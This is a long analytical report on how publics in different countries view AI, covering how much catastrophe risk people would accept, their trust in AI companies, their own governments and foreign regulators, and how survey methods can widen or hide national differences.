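People may also want a pause for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Americans had soured on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres before extinction entered mainstream debate.

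### The risk Australians would accept

Only one survey appears to have asked the public directly what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a stated benefit, and it covered only Australia. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the 933 Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

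Under the acceptance formula, anyone who refuses a 1% risk values the loss at more than 99 times the benefit, because *b*/(*b* + *L*) is below 1% only when *L* is greater than 99*b*. The median Australian's threshold for this offer is therefore about 1%. Everyone else's threshold is uncertain. Those who refused might have accepted 0.9% or no risk at all, and those who accepted might have accepted risks up to only 2% or up to 30%.

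Noetel also reports that 80% of Australians would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. These answers are strong evidence that Australians would give up a lot for safety, but not that they would accept the remaining 0.5% risk, because someone who wanted no advanced AI at all would still prefer the delay to going ahead at once.

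In the same survey, 94% of Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compares this with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The comparison is hard to turn into a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A flight is worth little to a passenger compared with their life, so the formula gives a very low threshold, but AI that cured major diseases could justify a higher one.

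*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the annual probability that a single person dies, from societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. Individual risk is the same whether separate accidents kill one person in a million each year or there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies together. Many people would consider the second much worse, since nobody would be left to mourn, rebuild or have children. We can't infer how much worse from an expectation of aviation-level safety, because a plane crash leaves almost everyone else alive.

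### How researchers could measure tolerance

A *choice experiment* could reveal much more than a single question. Researchers show each person a series of hypothetical projects with randomly varied features and ask whether to accept or refuse each one. One project might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation and offer everyone cures for most cancers. Another might have a 1-in-100 chance and offer the same cures only to countries with leading AI companies. Researchers can infer respondents' thresholds from their choices without asking them to state one.

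In a simple version, the attraction of a project is

*V* = *βB* − *γp*,

where *B* is the benefit in extra years of life, *p* is the chance of catastrophe in percentage points, and *β* and *γ* are the weights that best fit people's choices. A typical respondent is undecided when *V* is zero, so the threshold is *βB*/*γ*. Suppose that *β* turns out to be 0.1 and *γ* to be 2. An offer of 20 extra years then gives a threshold of 1%, and 40 years gives 2%. Researchers can also estimate *β* separately for benefits at home and abroad. If it were half as large when only foreigners gained the extra years, the threshold for 20 years would fall to 0.5%.

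This method suits comparisons between countries because the scenario states the probability. A Nigerian and a Canadian who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still consider the same 1% risk. Some people will ignore the stated figure and answer using their own estimate, so researchers should ask afterwards whether respondents believed it. The same benefit may also matter more in some places than in others. For example, a cancer drug is less useful to someone whose nearest hospital cannot administer it.

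Tolerance for very small probabilities is hard to measure with any method. GovAI's *Appendix B* records that the lowest answer on one American survey's scale was "less than 5% chance", which puts a 4% risk in the same category as one in a million. That category is too broad, since half of the Australians in Noetel's survey would refuse even a 1% risk. A finer scale helps only if people understand it. The Existential Risk Observatory found that many people who saw no danger from AI still gave a number for the chance of extinction, sometimes a high one. Researchers can check whether people understand the numbers by asking one group if they would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 and another if they would accept 1 in 100,000. If equal shares accept, people are probably reacting to the word "catastrophe" and ignoring the number.

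Enormous losses are also hard to grasp, because respondents would die whether a disaster killed everyone in their country or everyone on Earth, and they may give little extra weight to the billions of other deaths. An experiment should therefore vary the size of the catastrophe as well as its probability. It should also include a risk as low as one in a billion, to identify people who would reject the risk at any odds. Averaging their answers with everyone else's would produce a threshold that describes neither group.

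Some people may prefer not to think about an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that reminders of death make people defensive. When they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. The study was about how to mobilise the public, but the same defensiveness could lead survey respondents to dismiss a scenario without weighing it.

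Asking about extinction can also change what people think. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers because he thought its questions promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Giving people more time and information may produce more considered answers, but the choice of speakers then matters. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to 70%. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the public. A fairer test would randomly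 assign people to hear different speakers, then compare both their estimates of the risk and how much risk they would accept.

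## Trust in AI companies, governments and foreign powers

The Dutch were the second most worried people in Gallup's survey, yet roughly two-thirds or more of them trust their own country to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, 2025). But in a comparison of 28 countries in *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), only Australians and Canadians trusted ChatGPT less than the Dutch did. A single figure for "trust in AI" would hide this difference, so it helps to look separately at trust in companies, in people's own governments and in foreign powers.

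### Companies and their products

Ipsos asks people whether they trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. Across the countries it surveyed, 50% did in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The question covers banks with chatbots as well as developers of advanced models. In 2025, 55% trusted AI itself not to discriminate against any group. That suggests slightly more trust in the technology than in the companies that use it, although the two questions are about different risks.

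A larger study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It treated trust as a willingness to rely on AI, for example by acting on its output or giving it information. By that measure, 46% of people trusted AI systems (39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones). People in emerging economies were also more confident that industry would develop AI in the public interest.

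These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. But they surveyed people online, and Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Adjusting for education does not make up for the absence of villagers without internet access.

Morning Consult, an American polling company, asks people whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. It tracks AI brands in more than 40 countries, and covers ChatGPT in more of them than any other AI brand. Laughlin reports *net trust*, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. In 2026, ChatGPT's net trust ranged from +80.4 in Nigeria to +3.0 in Canada, with India at +72.5. It averaged +9.7 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, about 30 points below the average for the other 24 countries.

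Laughlin concludes that distrust is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. This fits recent changes in trust better than it fits levels of trust. Among the 15 countries with published changes, net trust in ChatGPT fell only in Australia, Canada and the United States over the year to April 2026. But it was +10.5 in Sweden and +10.0 in the Netherlands, slightly lower than in Britain and well below the +18.0 in the United States. Even in Canada, more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it.

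People often trust a product more than the company behind it. In March and April 2026, 32% of Americans trusted OpenAI and 23% distrusted it, while net trust in its product ChatGPT was about twice as high. Another 44% had no opinion of OpenAI, and 73% had no opinion of its rival Anthropic. An AI company can therefore have low net trust because many people have no opinion of it, and not only because people distrust it.

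The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, found a similar gap internationally. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% of people trusted AI chatbots in 2025 but only about 34% trusted AI companies. The results come from its Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations with people in 70 countries. Each round had about 1,000 participants, too few to compare the countries with one another. The questions' wording may explain part of the gap. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says the organisers asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, but whether companies "do what is right". A customer could think a company serves her well but treats its workers or competitors badly.

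### People's own governments

Trust in governments varies even more than trust in companies. In the Ipsos survey of spring 2025, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the 30 countries for which Stanford HAI gives figures. Singapore had the highest, at 81%, followed by Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%). The average was 54%. Trust was also low in some countries outside the English-speaking world, including Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%).

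Pew's results for the same spring are rather different. Pew asked whether people trusted their own *country* to regulate AI *effectively*, and 44% of Americans did, while 47% did not. Trust was lowest in Greece, at 22%. Ipsos has no figure for Greece, so its American result was the lowest only among the countries it surveyed. In Germany and the Netherlands, just under half of people trusted their government in the Ipsos survey, but roughly two-thirds or more trusted their country in Pew's. Trust was high in India in both surveys, at 65% in Ipsos's and 89% in Pew's.

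Wording probably accounts for some of this. A German who dislikes the current government may still think well of the country's courts and civil service, and could reasonably answer no to Ipsos and yes to Pew. Party loyalty affects answers even to Pew's broader question. Under Donald Trump, a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning Americans. An election could reverse that gap without any change in AI policy.

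*Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a later Pew survey of 5,119 American adults found more distrust, with 67% distrusting the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusting companies to manage it responsibly. In May 2026, Laughlin also found more distrust of the federal government than of AI companies. Americans who thought AI companies could not be trusted to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who thought they could by 14 points, and the margin for the federal government was 28 points. So Americans who distrust AI companies do not necessarily want the federal government to make the decisions instead.

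But Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in both countries trusted their own government most and their rival's least, with technology firms, research institutes and the EU in between. Li studied the global governance of AI, which may explain the contrast with Laughlin. An American who thinks her government uses AI badly at home might still want it, rather than a company or China, to write the world's rules for AI.

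People want AI regulated even when they distrust the authorities. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought their country's existing laws were sufficient. Clear majorities in all 47 countries supported international law and regulation. This is the closest these surveys come to worldwide agreement about who should control AI, but people agreed on a type of rule, and they may want a treaty without trusting any existing body to enforce it.

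### Foreign regulators

A Singaporean's trust in her own government is a poor guide to how safe she should feel from a worldwide AI catastrophe, because the regulators with the most direct authority over the leading developers are foreign to her, as they are to most people.

In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China. Trust in the United States was highest in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, at 60% or more, but people in most of the European countries broadly distrusted it. The EU's lead came partly from the choice of countries, since nine of the 25 were members. The median for the EU was 54% among members and 48% elsewhere.

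In Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to The News International. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, reports in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) that Pew asked the question in 12 countries and regions, so these medians leave out five of them.

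The medians of 27% and 43% come from different sets of countries, so they don't show that trust in China rose. The News International names five places where people trusted China more than either rival: Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. None of them was among the 25 countries surveyed in 2025. A survey limited to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia would have given China a much higher median even in 2025, because people in all four were already more likely to trust it than not.

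Some of the change may still be real. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, pointed out that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year. In the five places where China led, the share of people with a favourable opinion of it ranged from 56% in Bangladesh to 90% in Pakistan, compared with 11% in Japan, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026).

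People who like a foreign power are much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to do so in 2025, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. In Poland, the figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. Few respondents are likely to have studied how the United States or the EU regulates AI, so many were probably judging the power as a whole. If so, a trade dispute or a war could change trust in a country's AI regulation even if its rules stayed the same.

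Trust in regulators also varies with enthusiasm for AI. Mexicans who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than concerned ones to trust China to regulate it (56% against 32%), and excited Brazilians were more likely than concerned ones to trust the United States (58% against 30%). Li likewise found that people who thought AI good for society, and who supported international cooperation, trusted a wide range of bodies more, including the rival power. People who expect AI to turn out well may see less need for a strict regulator, in which case their optimism would produce their trust rather than the other way round.

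In Public First's 15-country poll, people trusted AI models from their own country most. Japan was the most trusted foreign source, just ahead of the United States, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. China attracted both strong trust and strong distrust, even though clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries thought it was ahead of the United States in AI capability. Few people are likely to have used a Japanese model, so Japan's position probably reflects the country's reputation more than experience of its AI.

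The table brings together results for seven countries. A dash means a figure is missing.

| Country | ChatGPT, net trust (Laughlin, 2026) | Own government (Ipsos, 2025) | Own country (Pew, 2025) | Other powers (Pew, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | +72.5 | 65% | 89% | 60% or more trust the US |
| Indonesia | +54.8 | 76% | About two-thirds or more | Half or more trust the US; more trust China than distrust it |
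| South Korea | +47.1 | 46% | – | Half or more trust the US |
| Germany | +21.8 | 49% | About two-thirds or more | Around 70% trust the EU |
| Japan | +21.0 | 32% | – | 7% trust China |
| United States | +18.0 | 31% | 44% | 43% trust the EU; 13% trust China |
| Netherlands | +10.0 | 48% | About two-thirds or more | Around 70% trust the EU |

On every measure, Indians and Indonesians are fairly trusting and Americans are fairly distrustful. Other countries can be similar in one kind of trust but differ widely in another. South Koreans and the Dutch trust their governments almost equally, but net trust in ChatGPT is 37 points higher in South Korea.

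### Trust as belief and trust as delegation

Trust can affect what people tell a pollster about risk in two ways. *Trust as belief* lowers the risk people perceive without changing how much risk they will accept, as when someone expects a competent regulator to catch dangerous systems. *Trust as delegation* means leaving the judgement to someone else. People who delegate may have no estimate of the danger and no threshold in mind. They accept a system if the government permits it, just as most people board a plane without asking how often that model crashes.

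Both might tell a pollster they are not worried. They would react differently if the regulator announced that a system it had approved carried a 3% chance of catastrophe. The man, who had assumed approved systems were much safer, might well object, while the woman might assume the regulator had good reasons.

Delegation works well for her only if the regulator's tolerance is close to the one she would have on reflection. Suppose she would accept a risk of no more than 1%, and that a new system is equally likely to carry a 0.5%, 3% or 10% chance of catastrophe. Without a regulator, her perceived risk is the average of the three, 4.5%. A regulator that can measure the risk perfectly approves any system below 5%. An approved system therefore carries a risk of either 0.5% or 3%, with an average of

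(0.5% + 3%)/2 = 1.75%.

The regulator is honest and never makes a mistake, and its approval cuts her perceived risk by more than half, to 1.75%, which is still above her limit. If she knew where the regulator drew the line, she would refuse to rely on its approval. If she assumed that it drew the line where she does, she would conclude that every approved system carried a 0.5% risk, and half the time she would actually be accepting a 3% risk.

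A calm population that greatly trusts its government may have no strong views of its own about catastrophe, and in that case the government's tolerance is the one that counts. Whether such trust amounts to consent is a separate question. The 81% in Singapore who expressed trust could include many people who leave the judgment to the government, or many who have looked at its record and think the danger is small, and the Ipsos question doesn't distinguish between them.

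A choice experiment could separate people's willingness to delegate from their perception of the risk. Researchers would describe the same project, with the same 1% chance of catastrophe, to everyone but vary who supervises it: the respondent's own government, an American company, the Chinese government or an international agency. If people believe the stated figure, their perceived risk would be the same for every supervisor, so any difference in acceptance would have to come from delegation, or from loyalty to their own side and dislike of the other. Researchers could then add a third answer, "I would leave this to the supervisor". People who chose it for every supervisor would be delegating in general, while those who chose it only for their own government would be showing confidence in that government.

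Some people may be ready to delegate decisions to AI itself. In CIP's consultations, 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. People who agreed may still not want AI to decide for them. These views still matter for catastrophic risk, because people could lose control by voluntarily handing it to AI.

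### From personal data to catastrophe

Everyday trust in AI companies is some evidence, though not proof, that people would trust them with catastrophic risk. Nigerians give ChatGPT a net score of +80.4, which may mean they are content for OpenAI to decide how dangerous a system it can build. Honesty and care are partly habits, so a company that protects medical records may well be more careful about safety tests than one that sells those records.

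But users have far better evidence about everyday reliability than about catastrophe. Suppose someone has asked a chatbot for help 1,000 times without suffering serious harm. If each use carried the same independent chance of harm, and that chance were 0.3%, the probability of such a clean record would be

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05.

She can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. No similar record exists for a catastrophe, which may need to happen only once and may come from a system far more capable than the one she has used. Every poll respondent would also report that humans have not gone extinct, however dangerous the technology, because nobody could answer a poll after extinction.

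The incentives also differ. A company that leaks personal data can lose customers and face fines, and its users can reasonably rely on its wish to avoid both. A large enough catastrophe might leave no customers or courts. The company's staff would want to survive, but they could still underestimate the danger. Even a sincere company might be unable to prevent a catastrophe, because nobody has yet shown how to control a system much more capable than people.

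Distrust carries over from one issue to another better than trust does. If a company hides a data breach, people have reason to doubt its safety reports, since both depend on candour. But protecting data well, which many banks also do, doesn't show that a company can be trusted on AI safety.

The surveys somewhat support treating the two separately. In all 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues studied, people trusted what AI systems can do more than they trusted their safety. Public First found that most people who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway, so heavy use of a product is not reliable evidence even of ordinary trust.

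Laughlin's American survey of 1,048 adults addressed trust more directly by asking which statements about AI companies people agreed with. Only 13% said the companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do, and the same share said the companies were open about risks. A third said the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns, and one in five saw a real risk that their products would end human civilisation. The 87% who did not call the companies sincere do not necessarily think them insincere, since some may have had no opinion. Even so, 13% is a small share in a country where more people trust ChatGPT than distrust it. Laughlin reports these answers only for the United States, and Nigerians or Indians might answer quite differently.

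## What explains the differences and how far surveys can show them

About 43% of people in Finland and 82% in the Philippines worry that AI and other machines will take over many human jobs within ten years. These figures are near the bottom and top of the range for the 29 countries that Bautista and colleagues compared in October 2026. But knowing where someone lives doesn't help much in predicting their answer, because differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest is between people in the same country.

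The data come from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a group of research institutes that ask people in their own countries the same questions. About 42,000 adults said how worried they were about jobs, and how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. None of the three questions was about catastrophe, on which countries might differ more or less.

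### How national averages can differ while most disagreement is domestic

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of all variation in people's answers that lies between countries:

*ICC* = *C*/(*C* + *P*),

where *C* is the variance between national averages and *P* is the average variance among people in the same country. It would be 0 if every country had the same average, and 1 if everyone agreed with their compatriots and only countries differed.

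Take five hypothetical countries of equal size in which 42%, 54%, 60%, 66% and 78% of people are worried. Count a worried person as 1 and anyone else as 0, so the overall average is 0.6. The variance between countries is

*C* = (0.18² + 0.06² + 0² + 0.06² + 0.18²)/5 = 0.0144.

If a share *s* of a country's people is worried, the variance within that country is *s*(1 − *s*), which averages 0.2256 across the five countries. The variance between countries is 0.0144, which makes the total 0.24. The intraclass correlation is the between-country share of that total, 0.0144/0.24, or 6%, even though the top and bottom countries are 36 points apart. Two people picked at random from the same country would give different answers 45% of the time, compared with 49% for two people from different countries. Bautista and colleagues used a version of the calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, which can give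 slightly different results.

National differences can matter even when the intraclass correlation is small. Most people in the first of these countries are not worried, while nearly four-fifths in the last are, so votes in the two countries could have opposite results.

An older survey with a different question gives almost the same result. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed Pew interviews conducted just before the pandemic with 32,330 adults in 20 economies. The share who thought AI good for society ranged from 43% in France to 85% in India, but the intraclass correlation, which measures the share of variation that lies between economies, was only 6.6%.

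The ISSP figure could be too low for the world as a whole, because 19 of the 29 countries are European, and China and all of Latin America are missing. But fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some of the variation between countries may be change over time. Careless answers also count as disagreement within countries, so not all of the 93% is settled opinion.

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) grouped 5,255 Americans by their answers to nine questions about AI. They classed 29% as extremely alarmed, 43% as concerned but pragmatic, 18% as moderate sceptics and 11% as ambivalent. The people most concerned about AI also tended to see speeding and drunk driving as worse problems, which suggests that part of a person's worry about AI comes from a general outlook on danger.

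### National income and awareness of AI

Richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*. But Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), which also gives results for the other 31 countries in the survey, found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous about AI and the most positive.

A rich country can be more nervous about AI than a poor one even if richer people are less nervous within each country. Suppose that in the rich country 70% of the poorer half and 50% of the richer half are nervous, while in the poor country the figures are 50% and 30%. Overall, 60% of people in the rich country are nervous, against 40% in the poor one. Personal wealth can't be what makes the rich country more nervous, so the cause must be something its rich and poor residents share, such as the news they read or the government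 they live under. Anyone who argues that people with comfortable lives should be more cautious has to explain why they are less nervous than their poorer neighbours.

Even across countries, the link between income and attitudes to AI is unreliable. In Rice and Wu's data, the most positive places after India were Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which are all rich. Brazil and Malaysia were about as positive as Britain.

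Awareness of AI is hard to separate from income. Pew Research Center found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI. But greater awareness does not always come with greater concern, which weakens it as an explanation for the anxiety in some rich countries. Japan had the highest awareness of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, with 53% of adults having heard a lot about AI, yet only 28% were mainly concerned about it. In Brazil, 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mainly concerned.

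Among individuals, the link is often reversed. People who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI and to be mainly excited about it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* concludes that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic, though they can be more concerned about particular risks.

National figures for knowledge of AI are doubtful. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that 39% of Indians felt they knew a lot about AI tools, compared with 4% of Japanese. But when Pew asked how much people had *heard* about AI, 53% of Japanese and 14% of Indians said a lot. Google's survey was online and Pew's Indian interviews were face to face, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of Indians. Modesty may also keep Japanese respondents from claiming knowledge.

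*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared national averages from Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country survey. A country's democracy score alone explained 49% of the variation in acceptance of AI, and adding three measures of AI literacy raised this to 88%. But if people in some countries are more inclined to answer any question positively, they will report both more skill with AI and more acceptance of it, which could explain part of that increase.

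### Expected economic gain

Carmichael (2025), in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those that most expect it to help their economies. Ipsos reported the same strong correlation in 2026 and suggested that people in excited countries want to change their economic position, while people in nervous ones want to protect theirs.

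Expectations of growth probably best explain the differences in excitement, but Ipsos reports the link only for national averages. The two answers may also not be fully independent, since someone who likes AI may predict growth for that reason, and someone who tends to agree with statements will agree with both.

New Zealand offers a partial test because the survey also covered personal benefits. Although 57% of workers there said AI had saved them time in the past year, only 20% of New Zealanders expected it to improve the economy, and 65% were nervous about it. This nervousness is more consistent with their expectations for the economy than with workers' own experience of AI. South Korea fits this pattern less well, since 74% of respondents there told Ipsos they were excited about AI despite their pessimism about jobs.

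### Trust in institutions

At the level of individuals, the evidence for trust is stronger than for any of the explanations above. Rice and Wu combined people's trust in their government, military, news media, scientists and business leaders into a score from 1 to 4. In 17 of the 20 economies, people with higher scores were significantly more likely to think AI is good for society, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, religiousness and views of science.

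On average, each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of a favourable answer by 1.75. For a person with a 65% chance of calling AI good, one more point raises that chance to about 76%. But one point is a large step on a four-point scale, and trust explained only about 1% of the variation in opinion. Trust in business leaders mattered most, while trust in the military did not matter at all.

The three exceptions were India, South Korea and Taiwan, which were among the most positive of all. People there liked AI whether or not they trusted their institutions. National averages from Ipsos don't show a simple link between trust and attitudes to AI either. Singaporeans were the most likely to trust their government to regulate AI in 2025, but 58% of them were nervous about AI products in 2026. Only about a third of Japanese people trusted theirs, and 31% were nervous.

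### Culture and political systems

For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 10,000 people how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. They found no significant correlation between a country's average fear and its GDP, religiosity or scores for cultural traits such as individualism. With only 20 countries, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers could have missed moderate effects.

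A narrower idea of culture explained the differences better. People rated how much each job requires eight traits, including warmth, fairness and imagination, and how much of each trait AI could ever have. For each trait on which they thought AI could meet the job's requirement, their fear of AI in that job was about one point lower on a 100-point scale. This match explained 0.4% of the variation in fear between individuals, but 40% of the variation between the averages for each job in each country.

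The contrast comes largely from averaging. When 500 people's answers are averaged, the effects of their individual moods, experiences and carelessness mostly cancel out, so a weak influence that they share becomes visible. Part of the 40% also reflects differences between jobs, since people everywhere fear AI judges more than AI journalists. Allowing for the job reduces the figure to 15%. A cause can therefore explain much of the difference between countries and still be nearly useless for predicting what any one person thinks.

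Kiss and Rosa-García propose that political systems help explain the differences. People in less democratic countries were more accepting of AI, and this accounted for 35–40% of the gap in acceptance between emerging and advanced economies. Individualism made little difference. They cite a theory that people used to unexplained decisions by officials object less to unexplained decisions by machines. The link held when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. But they had only one average per country, so they couldn't test whether the individuals most used to opaque government are the ones who accept AI.

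### Errors that can widen or hide the gaps

Online surveys reach too few poor and rural people. For one survey, Ipsos (2025) recruited respondents through its own panels, partner companies' panels and *river sampling*, which recruits people while they browse the web. Its 2026 survey had too few poor and rural people in 15 of its 32 countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and China. Since better-off people are more positive about AI, these samples exaggerate how far the poorer countries differ from the West.

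Pew's face-to-face interviews suggest that the error is substantial. In Ipsos' survey, 76% of Indonesians agreed that AI products excited them. In Pew's, 14% were mainly excited and 49% were equally excited and concerned. Even counting both groups as excited, the total is only 63%.

A habit of agreeing with statements could account for some of the remainder. In India, 79% of people told Ipsos that AI products excited them and 63% that the products made them nervous, so at least 42% agreed with both. Many may have meant it. But suppose that a share *a* of respondents agrees with anything, and that among the rest a share *E* is excited and a share *N* nervous. Ipsos would then record

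excited = *a* + (1 − *a*)*E* and nervous = *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*.

If *a* were 40%, the true figures among the other Indians would be 65% excited and 38% nervous. The habit inflates both feelings, so it exaggerates optimism in surveys that mostly ask people to agree with favourable statements. It would also hide a real difference in worry, since Americans (64%) look no more nervous than Indians. Subtracting the nervous percentage from the excited one removes the inflation, because the two *a*s cancel and leave (1 − *a*)(*E* − *N*).

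People appear more cautious about AI when survey questions don't ask them to agree with a statement. YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* asked people to describe their feelings about AI's growing role, and Indonesians were the most likely to choose "cautious", at 34%. Intensity scales have a similar problem, because people in some countries choose high ratings more readily. Indians scored among the highest on Dong and colleagues' fear scale.

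Translation can push results either way. "Concerned" in English covers anything from mild interest to alarm, and a translator may have to pick a word that is clearly weaker or stronger. "Risk" can become a word closer to "danger", which would lower the share of people who accept it. Comparing countries that share a language provides a rough check. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, 62–67% of people were nervous in each of the six mainly English-speaking Western countries, compared with 44–52% in the six Spanish-speaking ones. A difference in wording would produce this pattern, but shared news media could too. Excitement ranged from 43% in Argentina to 65% in Peru, and translation can hardly explain a gap between two Spanish-speaking countries.

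Where governments promote AI and punish dissent, people may hide their doubts, which would make authoritarian countries look more optimistic than they are. Kiss and Rosa-García's results fit this explanation, but they are also consistent with people there really being more accepting. Dong and colleagues' survey favours the second explanation, since Saudis were among the most afraid and so did not all feel obliged to sound enthusiastic. Guarded answers also can't explain why people in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which are democracies, are so positive.

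The doubt is greatest for China, where 83% of people told Ipsos they were excited, the highest share of any country surveyed. Neither the ISSP comparison nor Pew's 2025 survey covered China, so the figure can't be checked against a face-to-face or probability survey from either source. (A *probability survey* selects people at random from nearly the whole population.) Researchers could check it with a *list experiment*, which lets people report a worry without admitting it directly. Half the respondents would see three harmless statements, and the other half would see the same three plus "AI worries me". Each person would say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages were 1.5 and 1.9, the difference would mean that about 40% of people were worried.

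Finally, people who barely know what AI is may give no answer. About a quarter of Indians didn't answer Pew's question on concern and excitement, compared with about 2% of Americans. This lowers the share of Indians counted as concerned and makes the gap with the United States look too wide. Counting only people who answered raises the share who were mainly concerned from 19% to 26% in India and from 50% to 51% in the United States, which narrows the gap from 31 points to 25.

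### Which gaps appear in more than one kind of survey

Ipsos surveyed people online in 2026, and Pew used interviews and probability panels in 2025. The two surveys have 22 countries in common. Their national figures for excitement are barely related, with a correlation of 0.18, while those for nervousness or concern have a correlation of 0.40. Subtracting the negative share from the positive one removes the effect of a habit of agreeing, and the correlation rises to 0.56. The table shows this difference for 12 countries, alongside Rice and Wu's older results. A dash means a figure is missing.

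| Country | Ipsos, 2026: excited minus nervous | Pew, 2025: mainly excited minus mainly concerned | Rice and Wu, 2019–20: AI good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | +34 | +6 | 78% |
| Israel | +9 | +8 | – |
| India | +16 | −3 | 85% |
| Japan | +16 | −12 | 78% |
| Germany | −4 | −12 | 54% |
| Indonesia | +33 | −18 | – |
| Italy | +2 | −38 | 70% |
| Brazil | +11 | −38 | 55% |
| Britain | −33 | −26 | 54% |
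| Australia | −31 | −36 | 59% |
| Canada | −41 | −36 | 57% |
| United States | −31 | −40 | 56% |

The balances in the first two columns can't be compared by size, because Pew offered a middle answer and Ipsos did not. The order of countries is a better guide. Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons are more negative about AI than South Koreans, Indians and Japanese in all three surveys, which used different questions and ways of reaching people. Israelis are also more positive than those four English-speaking publics in both surveys that include them. The gap existed before ChatGPT, so recent events in American politics or the AI industry can't be its only cause.

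The evidence for optimism in middle-income countries is much weaker. Brazilians appear hopeful in Ipsos's online survey, but in Pew's face-to-face interviews their balance of opinion was almost as negative as Americans'. Indonesians fall from near the top of the Ipsos ranking to the middle of Pew's. The lack of villagers in the online samples may explain the gaps in both countries, but not in Italy, where Ipsos considers its sample representative of adults under 75 and the two surveys still differ by 40 points. Italians may interpret the two questions differently.

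## Unequal benefits and how they change the risk worth taking

Thailand is one of the countries most excited about AI, but only 13.4% of its working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The figure was 64.3% in Singapore and 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), a Thai report on Microsoft's latest estimates. People in poorer countries may have more to gain from AI than people in rich ones, but so far they have used it less.

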